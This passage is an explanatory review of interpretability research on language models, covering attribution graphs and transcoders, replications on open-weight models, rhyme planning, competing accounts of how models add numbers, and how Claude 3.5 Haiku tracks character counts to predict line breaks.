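If the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and that feature gets 80% of its input from a token and 20% from another error node, completeness is 0.80 and the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. On one representative prompt, the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Per-layer transcoders had similar completeness (0.78) but scored 0.37 on replacement, because their paths have more steps and each step loses some of the input to error nodes.

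High scores don't guarantee that the features work the way the original model does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence values predicted the sizes of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a single edge is more trustworthy than a long chain.

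Cross-layer features can also hide steps. For an analogy prompt that required naming Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features also reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the model works if the two concepts do reinforce each other in the original model.

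### What other teams reproduced

Because Haiku's weights are not public, other teams could only rebuild the method and try it on open-weight models. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire published a joint report on these efforts, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

Attribution graphs had at least three implementations. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, which works on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. EleutherAI independently released a library called Attribute. Goodfire wrote its own version and used it on GPT-2. By then, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

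According to the joint report, these versions reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though with some missing or uninterpretable parts. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were smaller. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Gemma 2 2B's circuit for multi-step recall looks similar to Claude's.

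This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's code, but weaker evidence that the circuit reproduces, since "looks similar" is a judgement about simplified diagrams. The two models have different features, so their circuits can't be compared edge by edge. A fairer test would be to run the state swap on a few hundred city prompts in each open model and count how often the answer changes to the new state's capital.

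The joint report also compared ways of training transcoders and found that better imitation doesn't always give better graphs. In one test on GPT-2, the researchers trained a transcoder further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The mismatch (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection to each layer's transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but usually didn't raise the replacement score. Anyone training a transcoder for circuit work should therefore check the graphs it produces as well as how closely it imitates the model.

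In many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important steps. The transcoders could also break up geometric structure in the model's activations, which matters especially for addition.

### Why a graph is a trace and not an algorithm

An attribution graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model computed that sum, but not how it adds numbers in general. The joint report compares the graph to an execution trace, which records the steps a program took on one run but not the branches it would have taken with other inputs.

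Researchers build each attribution graph from a single prompt, using that prompt's attention patterns and error nodes. They also multiply each edge by the source feature's activation on that prompt and leave out features that weren't active. The Dallas graph can therefore show that "Texas" led to "Austin", but not how Haiku stores the capitals of the other 49 states. The "California" features from the Oakland graph worked when substituted into the Dallas prompt, which is evidence of a shared procedure that neither graph could have shown alone.

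The part of each connection that runs directly through the residual stream, from one feature's decoder to another's encoder, stays the same across prompts. In principle, researchers could use these fixed weights to draw one circuit for all inputs. But because millions of features share the stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together, or by looking only at features involved in a narrow task. The joint report suggests merging the graphs of many prompts.

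### A test on a known mechanism

Hanna and colleagues had traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small to neurons in the late MLP layers, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare an attribution graph with a known mechanism. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The resulting replacement model chose the right token 59% of the time.

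They built one graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest-scoring outputs, they took the 16 features with the strongest edges. They then varied the start year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible answer.

Several features clearly fitted the task. The strongest input to the answer "18" was a layer-8 feature that tends to activate before the later years in texts full of dates, and even before a year in Roman numerals. But it favoured answers above 12 whatever the start year, and answers above 60 most of all. After a start year of 1790, it would still wrongly favour 62. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found depended much more on the start year.

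Other features were too narrow. One affected the answer only when the start year ended in a number between 06 and 14, and another only when it ended in 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. One fairly influential feature favoured *small* numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd start years, and also activated on the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

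Using a single prompt probably explains part of the mismatch. A feature that always favours years above 12 is useful after 1711, so it ranks highly in that graph even though it would be useless after 1790. Goodfire suggests that ranking features by their average influence across many start years might remove it. The researchers also didn't suppress any features to see whether GPT-2's answers changed, and they hand-picked the examples they describe. The method found relevant parts of a known mechanism with much less manual work, but someone who had only this graph could easily have misunderstood how GPT-2 compares years.

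### Which edges survive a change of threshold?

The pruning thresholds are one source of variation that costs almost nothing to test. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes the same attribution graph several times with different settings and gives each edge a stability score:

*stability = number of settings that keep the edge ÷ number of settings*

The consensus circuit contains only edges with a stability of 1. Parekh treats other edges that survive in at least half the settings as possible alternative routes, and the rest as noise.

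When the settings are nested, so that each stricter one keeps only some of the edges kept by the looser one, the consensus is just the strictest graph. For example, if a loose setting keeps edges a, b, c and d, and a strict one keeps only a and b, the consensus is a and b. This happened on all 50 prompts that Parekh tried in Gemma 2 2B with three nested settings. The solution is to loosen one threshold while tightening the other, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many of their edges, and another keeps many nodes but few of their edges. If one setting keeps a, b and c, and another keeps b, c and d, the consensus is b and c, which neither setting would have given alone.

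With nine such settings, the resulting graphs had an average Jaccard index of only 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B, so the analyst's choice matters here too, as it did in Mahale's searches. Parekh compared the consensus with equally large sets of edges chosen in other ways. The measure was "influence retained", the total absolute weight of the chosen edges divided by that of the full graph:

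| Result with nine settings | Gemma 2 2B (50 prompts) | Llama 3.2 1B (20 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Average influence retained | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Prompts where the consensus retained more than the highest-ranked edges | 47 | 19 |
| Prompts where it retained more than random edges | 37 | 20 |
| Prompts where it was identical to the graph from one setting | 8 | 0 |

In Gemma, the consensus did no better on 13 of 50 prompts than edges drawn at random from the pruned graphs. The influence-retained metric also measures only the weights in the graph, not the effect on the model.

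A patching test on 20 prompts did measure that effect. Patching the consensus nodes achieved 57% of the effect of patching every node kept by at least one setting, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes. But Parekh lists this test among the analyses with three settings, which were nested. If the test used those settings, its result supports an ordinary strictly pruned graph and is little evidence that combining settings helps. The main claim about size, that the consensus has a fortieth of the edges kept by at least one setting, also matches a run with nested settings, which went from 25,478 edges to 625.

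The stability score is still worth reporting, since it adds about 5% to the computing time, but it covers only one of the choices behind a graph. Parekh names the feature dictionary as another and leaves combining several transcoders to future work. The choice of dictionary could matter more than the thresholds, given how much Paulo and Belrose's sparse autoencoders varied between random starts. Ameisen and colleagues also found that the "during" features became narrower as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder would produce different nodes for the same prompt. To test whether a circuit survives these choices, researchers could train several transcoders on one open model, let different people group the features, and see whether the same swaps still work.

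### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku chooses rhymes in advance. They asked it for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing these features and activating a "green" feature could change the final word, but only when done at the line break. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

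Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a claim that could fail. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word later, and not just as the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for the word.

They give an example close to the Dallas prompt. Given the text "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

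A very simple case met both conditions. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. In the largest model's graphs, "accountant" features activated features that promote "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on failed prompts made it much more likely, but multiplying random features didn't help.

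The results for couplets were weaker. Near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen models attended back to the end of the first line and retrieved its rhyme sound. To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. In the largest models this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the models passed the forward test. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

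For the backward test, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without the intervention, then had the model complete them. If the altered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from those lines. With the intervention still on, it produced the new rhyme about equally often from both. Results for the larger models slightly favored planning, and the models seemed to use a few features to plan short phrases such as "in the night", but they seldom planned a whole line.

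*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion without transcoders. It covered 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers averaged its activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages at a single token. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

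For their backward test, they deleted the first line as well as the last word and asked the model to complete what was left. Only the remaining words could indicate the rhyme. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the rate for steered lines was close to the rate for ordinary ones.

The difference between the tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model could get the rhyme directly and needed few hints from the second line. Deleting the first line makes the test more sensitive. But a line that ends "bathed in golden" leads to "light" even if the model chose the rhyme only three words earlier. Maar and colleagues found that the two attention heads that did most to carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Both results therefore fit models that plan a short phrase.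 Deleting the last half of each line, instead of only the last word, would show whether the planning starts earlier.

Storing the plan at the line break, as Haiku does, is less common. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained classifiers to predict the rhyme from a model's activations. In Gemma 3, the classifiers were more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the next line, by 0.11 in the 1B model and 0.38 in the 27B model. This suggests that larger models store more information about the rhyme at the line break, though a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

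## Addition: two accounts of the same computation

Whether a model plans its rhymes depends partly on how strictly we define planning. Addition leaves less room for argument, because every sum has one right answer and researchers can test every pair of two-digit numbers. Even so, two teams published very different accounts of it in early 2025. Ameisen and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features that work like entries in a table of small sums. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open-weight models and concluded that the models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation.

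### A table of small sums

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They also plotted each feature's activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

Haiku computes the sum along parallel paths. In one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. In another, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a feature for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the correct answer.

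The features for pairs are the lookup-table entries. The same 6-and-9 entry serves 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and many other sums. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) instead describes each sum as having its own entry, which would require a larger table.

Haiku may need such entries because a feature can only add up its inputs and become active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose one feature had to detect every sum equal to 5. It would be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs in those two sums are the same as in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so

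*input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)*

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature will also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs a step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum, which the lookup features provide.

To test the graph, the researchers again suppressed groups of features by reversing the sign of their values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened everything on the last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the rough-size path but left the last digit mostly intact. Suppressing the 6-and-9 entry spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

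This is good evidence that the paths are separate, but the wrong answers are harder to explain. The answer 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if Haiku had counted the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

One graph can't show a rule for all sums, so Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed connections among all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. They again found that features for single numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for sums. The table is therefore not just a result of studying one prompt.

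### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers. They gave the same 10,000 sums to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers had a part that grew steadily with the number and other parts that repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Adding a period of 100 gave this formula for a number *a*:

*helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]*

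The brackets hold nine values, which the fitted matrix *C* maps to a vector in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and the linear term *a* stretches the circles into a helix.

To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle. A number's angle is 360° × number ÷ period, ignoring full turns. For 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
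|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other rows are needed because neighbouring numbers on the last row's circle of 100 are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 10° could turn 95 into about 92. On the circle of 10, neighbours are 36° apart, and the same error wouldn't change the last digit. The large circle gives a rough size and the small ones correct it, much as Haiku's paths do.

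To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched the helix's approximation of a number into a sum with a different first number, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for the patched-in number. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer and the helix by 7.21. The top principal components, a general-purpose summary of the same size, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's representation of numbers has some structure that the helix doesn't capture.

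In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle step uses an identity from trigonometry:

*cos(a + b) = cos(a) × cos(b) − sin(a) × sin(b)*

However, they could not find this calculation in the model, so they inferred the rotation from those layers' inputs and outputs. Haiku's graph shows a lookup table at this same step, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

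### How a curve becomes a list of features

The helix may be missing from Haiku's graph because transcoder training rewards accurate output and few active features, but doesn't reward keeping neighbouring numbers close together.

Feature activations can't be negative, so a transcoder could represent ten digits on a circle with four features, one each for up, down, left and right. Eight of the ten digits would then need two active features. With one feature per digit, only one is ever active. Both versions can reproduce the circle exactly, but the penalty on active features favours the second. A reader can't tell from the second version's list of features that 5 lies between 4 and 6. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can slightly reduce their loss by covering a curve with many features in this way, possibly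 at the expense of rarer features.

The joint replication report that Lindsey and colleagues introduced calls this "shattering" and gives addition as its example. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the effect more closely in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations for years lie along a curve. Most of the autoencoders split that curve into features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and features for the decade. This closely resembles Haiku's split between last digit and rough size.

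Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can cover the same curve equally well. This could partly explain why dictionaries trained from different random starts disagree. If so, the curve might reproduce even though its features don't. The researchers recovered some curves by grouping features that tended to be active together or to exclude each other, but they consider this workaround unreliable.

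Another option is to replace the transcoder. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that the lookup table is accurate in a sense, but argue that it misses structure and would need an astronomical number of features to cover everything a model computes. Each unit in their replacement applies a small matrix to the residual stream instead of adding a fixed vector. Since a matrix can rotate a circle, one unit could in principle add 9 to any last digit, where the lookup table would need ten entries.

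In Haiku's middle layer, even the smallest of these replacements gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the replacements' responses to small changes in the input were also closer to the original layer's. But it is harder to tell what a matrix does than what a feature stands for, and the work is preliminary.

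### Both accounts in one model

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found much of the missing step in Llama-3.1-8B. In the layer-18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Silencing them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron contributes an arrow on its circle, and the arrows add up to an arrow that points to 22.

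The same neurons can look like table entries if we consider only their inputs. Neurons in Llama multiply two signals. In one neuron, during the task about hours, the first signal responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This resembles the entry "0 + 1" in a table of remainders, but the neuron's output is an arrow on the circle of 5. 28 neurons are also too few for a full table, which would need 100 entries for last digits alone. In plain addition the pattern is less tidy, because both signals in every neuron respond to both numbers.

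This circuit also explains some of the model's mistakes. When asked which month comes six months after August, Llama first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues patched the relevant activations from questions about months into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually gave the sum, sometimes with an extra 100. Even when the activations came from questions Llama had answered wrongly, the sum was right 63% of the time. Many of its calendar mistakes therefore arise in the conversion rather than the addition.

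*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines how transcoders represent these 28 neurons. In three public transcoders, most of the features that write to the directions used for addition were close copies of the neurons. Removing the copies' contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. For this step, the transcoders mostly kept neurons that the model already had. Shattering may still explain why the helix disappears from the representation of numbers, but it is a weaker explanation for the table-like features that combine numbers.

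Features that copy a neuron are also more likely to reproduce. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. In the smallest pair, with about 32,000 features per transcoder, roughly 94% of the neuron copies had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about 9% of the remaining features. The difference was smaller with another type of transcoder, because many of its other features also recurred. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind used for Haiku, may contain fewer copies, because the features that write most to later layers tend to resemble neurons least.

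### Rivals, levels or different models?

In Llama, the two accounts seem to describe one mechanism at two levels. One describes the information passed between layers as circles, and the other describes how table-like neurons in one layer combine it. Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics" spread over specialised neurons, as summarised in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026). Kantamneni and Tegmark followed that work in their choice of models, so different models can't be the only reason one study found a helix and the other a collection of heuristics.

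The two accounts would conflict if, under one, the model stored each pair of digits separately and, under the other, it applied one rule to all pairs. To test this, researchers could remove the 6-and-9 entry and run all 10,000 sums. If the entry is a separate memory, removing it should impair only the 200 sums that pair a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9. If it is one of several arrows on a circle, removing it should also impair other sums, with errors in the direction predicted from the missing arrow.

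An experiment on Llama has already produced one result of the second kind. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the two neurons with a period of 2, the model shifted towards neighbouring answers, which were odd when the right answer was even and vice versa. Haiku's two wrong answers don't fit a simple circle so well. Reversing an arrow on the circle of 10 turns 6 into 1 and 9 into 4, so both answers should have ended in 0, but they ended in 8 and 1, although suppressing a few features may not reverse the whole arrow.

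Haiku may also add differently from Llama. The argument that a feature can't detect a sum in one step applies to units that only add their inputs, so it doesn't apply to Llama's neurons, which multiply theirs. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learned addition from scratch with each answer as a single token, several strategies were possible, and the resulting representation varied randomly with the training algorithm. Some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't match any of the helix's periods.

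The most direct test would be to fit a helix to Haiku's own activations and rotate the circle of 10 by one step at the first number. If the last digit of the answer then rises by one whatever the second number is (with 9 becoming 0), Haiku is applying a general rule, even if a transcoder displays it as a table. If the rotation works for only some pairs of digits, the table is probably the better description. The test needs no transcoder, but outsiders couldn't run it on Haiku.

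## Linebreaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a circuit described by its geometry

Anthropic's researchers did find curves in Haiku's activations when they studied a different task, which involves counting characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku predicts where a line ends in text that wraps at a fixed width.

Emails, source code, scanned articles and court rulings often contain a newline wherever the next word would have taken the line past a length limit. A model that continues such text has to predict these newlines. In the researchers' main example, the limit is 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word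 is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should write it without a newline.

A person can see how much room is left on a line, but Haiku receives only a list of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. The line-length limit is also unstated, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have taken it to 53, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. At a limit of 52, "aluminum" would fit, so some uncertainty is reasonable, and Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

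### Why line breaks suit this kind of study

Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that are common in a model's training data and that the model does consistently well, because they expect such tasks to have clearer mechanisms. Linebreaking meets both criteria. They cite earlier work that sorted the skills of a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters into clusters, where linebreaking was among the 400 largest clusters.

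The task is also easy to measure exactly. The researchers removed all newlines from a collection of prose and put them back at the last word boundary before a chosen limit. They used limits of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters, which gave 28 versions of each text. At every token they knew the number of characters so far, the limit and the space left. Haiku adapted to every limit, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

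This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a first case to study. A circuit for a task that the model does badly may explain very little, as with the agreement circuits in the two Llama models. But we can't conclude from one success that natural tasks generally have clearer mechanisms, because the researchers didn't study an unnatural task in the same way. Anyone who follows the advice will also tend to pick behaviours that depend on a known, measurable quantity, and many of the behaviours that worry people in a product don't depend on one.

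### From a graph to a curve

The team first tried to find the mechanism without features, using patching and probes (small models trained to read a quantity from activations). They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they trained probes for a mixture of the current position and the line width, which Haiku represents separately. They also did not expect Haiku to represent the line width only at newline tokens.

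The researchers identified the relevant quantities from an attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt. In the graph, features for the position in the current line and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. These distance features combine with features for the next word to activate features that predict a newline.

An ordinary attribution graph can't show why an attention head attends where it does, so the researchers also split one head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The most important pair was a feature for a current count of 35 to 50 characters and a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters.

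To find related features, the researchers averaged each feature's activity at every character count in their wrapped texts. The features came from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary whose features can each describe several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million features rose and fell smoothly with the count. Two of them were active at the word "called", for instance, one covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the features are less precise on long lines.

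Judging by examples of text that activated them, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines. The team understood how they differed only after testing them on the wrapped texts. One family represents how much space was left at the end of the previous line, which helps predict the word after a newline. If a line ended with eight characters to spare, the next word is probably at least eight characters long, or it would have gone on that line. Someone grouping features by hand in an attribution graph could easily mislabel this family.

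Usually two or three neighbouring count features were active together, one fading as the next grew stronger, which suggested that the features were approximating a continuous curve. The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve, the character-count manifold. The ten features alone reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

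### Estimating the count

The count begins with the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. They already contain information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into an approximate running count.

Each of the important heads in layer 0 (the first layer) attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line. After that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. How much attention the newline gets therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, and a token has about four characters on average. If *s* is the number of tokens for which a head stays on the newline and *r* is the number of tokens over which it can later spread its attention, then

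*estimate while attending to the newline ≈ s × 4 characters*

*estimate once it no longer attends to the newline ≈ (s + r) × 4 characters, adjusted for the length of recent tokens*

For one head that the researchers describe in detail, *s* is about 4. While this head attends to the newline, its output is evidence for counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. Once its attention has moved completely away from the newline, its output is evidence for a count of about 40. Short recent tokens shift this towards 10 to 35, and long ones shift it towards higher counts. While the head's attention is only partly on the newline, its output is a blend of the two.

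One such head gives only a crude estimate, but others shift their attention away from the newline at different points, and the sum of their outputs is more accurate. Five heads in layer 0 account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%, because the heads in layer 1 can use layer 0's estimate as well as the token lengths.

The heads in layer 0 also have to build the curve together, because each head's output lies close to a straight line and only the sum is strongly curved. A head's output is a weighted mixture of its inputs, so it can't add much curvature that the inputs don't already have. The researchers left the MLP layers out of this analysis because attention affected the count about four times as much.

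The estimate is still quite noisy after layer 1, where probes trained to read the count had a typical error of 5 characters. In the "aluminum" example, a single character separates a word that fits from one that doesn't. Some of the error may come from the probes, and the representation becomes sharper in the next few layers, but the researchers did not study how Haiku handles the remaining uncertainty.

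### Why one dimension is too few

A simple probe can predict the count almost perfectly from a single direction in the residual stream, explaining 98.5% of the variation. But storing the count only as a position along that direction would be badly suited to comparing it with the line width, which the model also has to do.

An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying each by a matrix of its own and then taking their dot product:

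*match = (query matrix × count vector) · (key matrix × width vector)*

If both quantities lie along one direction, with each vector's length equal to the number it represents, the match is the count times the width, up to a constant. A count of 45 and a width of 50 give 2,250, while a count of 20 and a width of 150 give 3,000. The second match is higher even though 130 characters remain, compared with 5 in the first. Rescaling or shifting the numbers doesn't help, because the match still grows steadily and never peaks where the two are close.

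Now put both quantities on a circle, with 2° for each character. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when count and width are equal. If the head first rotates the count by 10°, the highest match comes when the width is 5 characters more than the count:

- A count of 45 becomes 90° + 10° = 100°. A width of 50 is also at 100°, so the match is 1.
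- A count of 20 becomes 50°, which is 50° from the same width, so the match is 0.64.
- A count of 145 becomes 300°, and so does a width of 150, so the match is 1 again.

The same rotation therefore detects an approaching limit at any width.

A single direction also makes it hard to tell neighbouring counts apart. The vectors would have to become very long to fit 150 well-separated points, and the model rescales its vectors before each layer reads them, which removes most of the difference in length. Six dimensions are a compromise between a single direction and 150 directions at right angles, which would keep every count separate but take up far too much of the residual stream.

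### Why the curve ripples

As with the helix for numbers, a single slow circle isn't precise enough. At 2° per character, two counts that differ by 10 still have a similarity of 0.94. A second circle that turns five times as fast, at 10° per character, separates them much better. With both circles weighted equally, the similarity of two counts is the average of two cosines:

| Difference between counts | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
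|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 18 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 36 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The similarity falls much faster than before, but it rises again at a difference of 36, where the fast circle returns to its starting point. Seen in three dimensions, the combined curve is a rippled loop. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are slightly similar again, though this rebound is much fainter than in the example here.

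They argue that ripples are the best available solution when many points have to share a few dimensions. Ideally, each count would resemble its neighbours and be at right angles to all the others, but this takes as many dimensions as there are counts. The closest approximation in five dimensions has ripples. Ripples also appeared in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest.

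However, the simulation doesn't account for another requirement. A head has to slide the whole curve along itself with one matrix, which is possible for curves made of circles but not for most rippled curves. Haiku's curve is close to one made of circles, since sine and cosine waves account for at most 10 percentage points less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible.

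In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) attribute similar ripples to the statistics of text. How often two months or two years appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. The researchers prove that in simple word-embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur together, this regularity produces a curve made of waves. The slow, large waves give the curve its overall shape, and the faster, smaller ones add the ripples. The predictions also matched how large language models represent months and years.

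The two explanations share most of their mathematics, because both begin with similarities that depend only on distance. But character counts aren't words and seldom appear in the text, so the proof about word frequencies doesn't directly cover them. The proof still means that ripples alone are weak evidence that training shaped the counting curve to save space. The stronger evidence for Haiku is that its attention heads use the curve's shape.

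### Measuring the space left

At each newline, Haiku uses a second curve to store the width of the line that has just ended. It seems to compute this width much as it computes the running count, though partly with different heads.

The two curves are poorly aligned in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for every count with those for every width, and the highest cosine similarity was about 0.25. When they passed the same directions through the query and key matrices of what they call a boundary head, the highest similarity rose to about 1, at counts slightly below the width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

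A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. The first head's output is similar with 5 characters left and with 17 left, because its response rises and then falls as the line fills up. So Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output lies nearly along a line, but their sum forms a curve in two dimensions with the values evenly spaced. Two dimensions are enough because the range is much smaller than for the full count.

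The geometry was useful for prediction as well as description. After finding one boundary head, the researchers reasoned that its output could not be curved enough, so there must be others, which they then found. A list of the features connected to the first head would not have suggested the other heads so directly.

### Does the next word fit?

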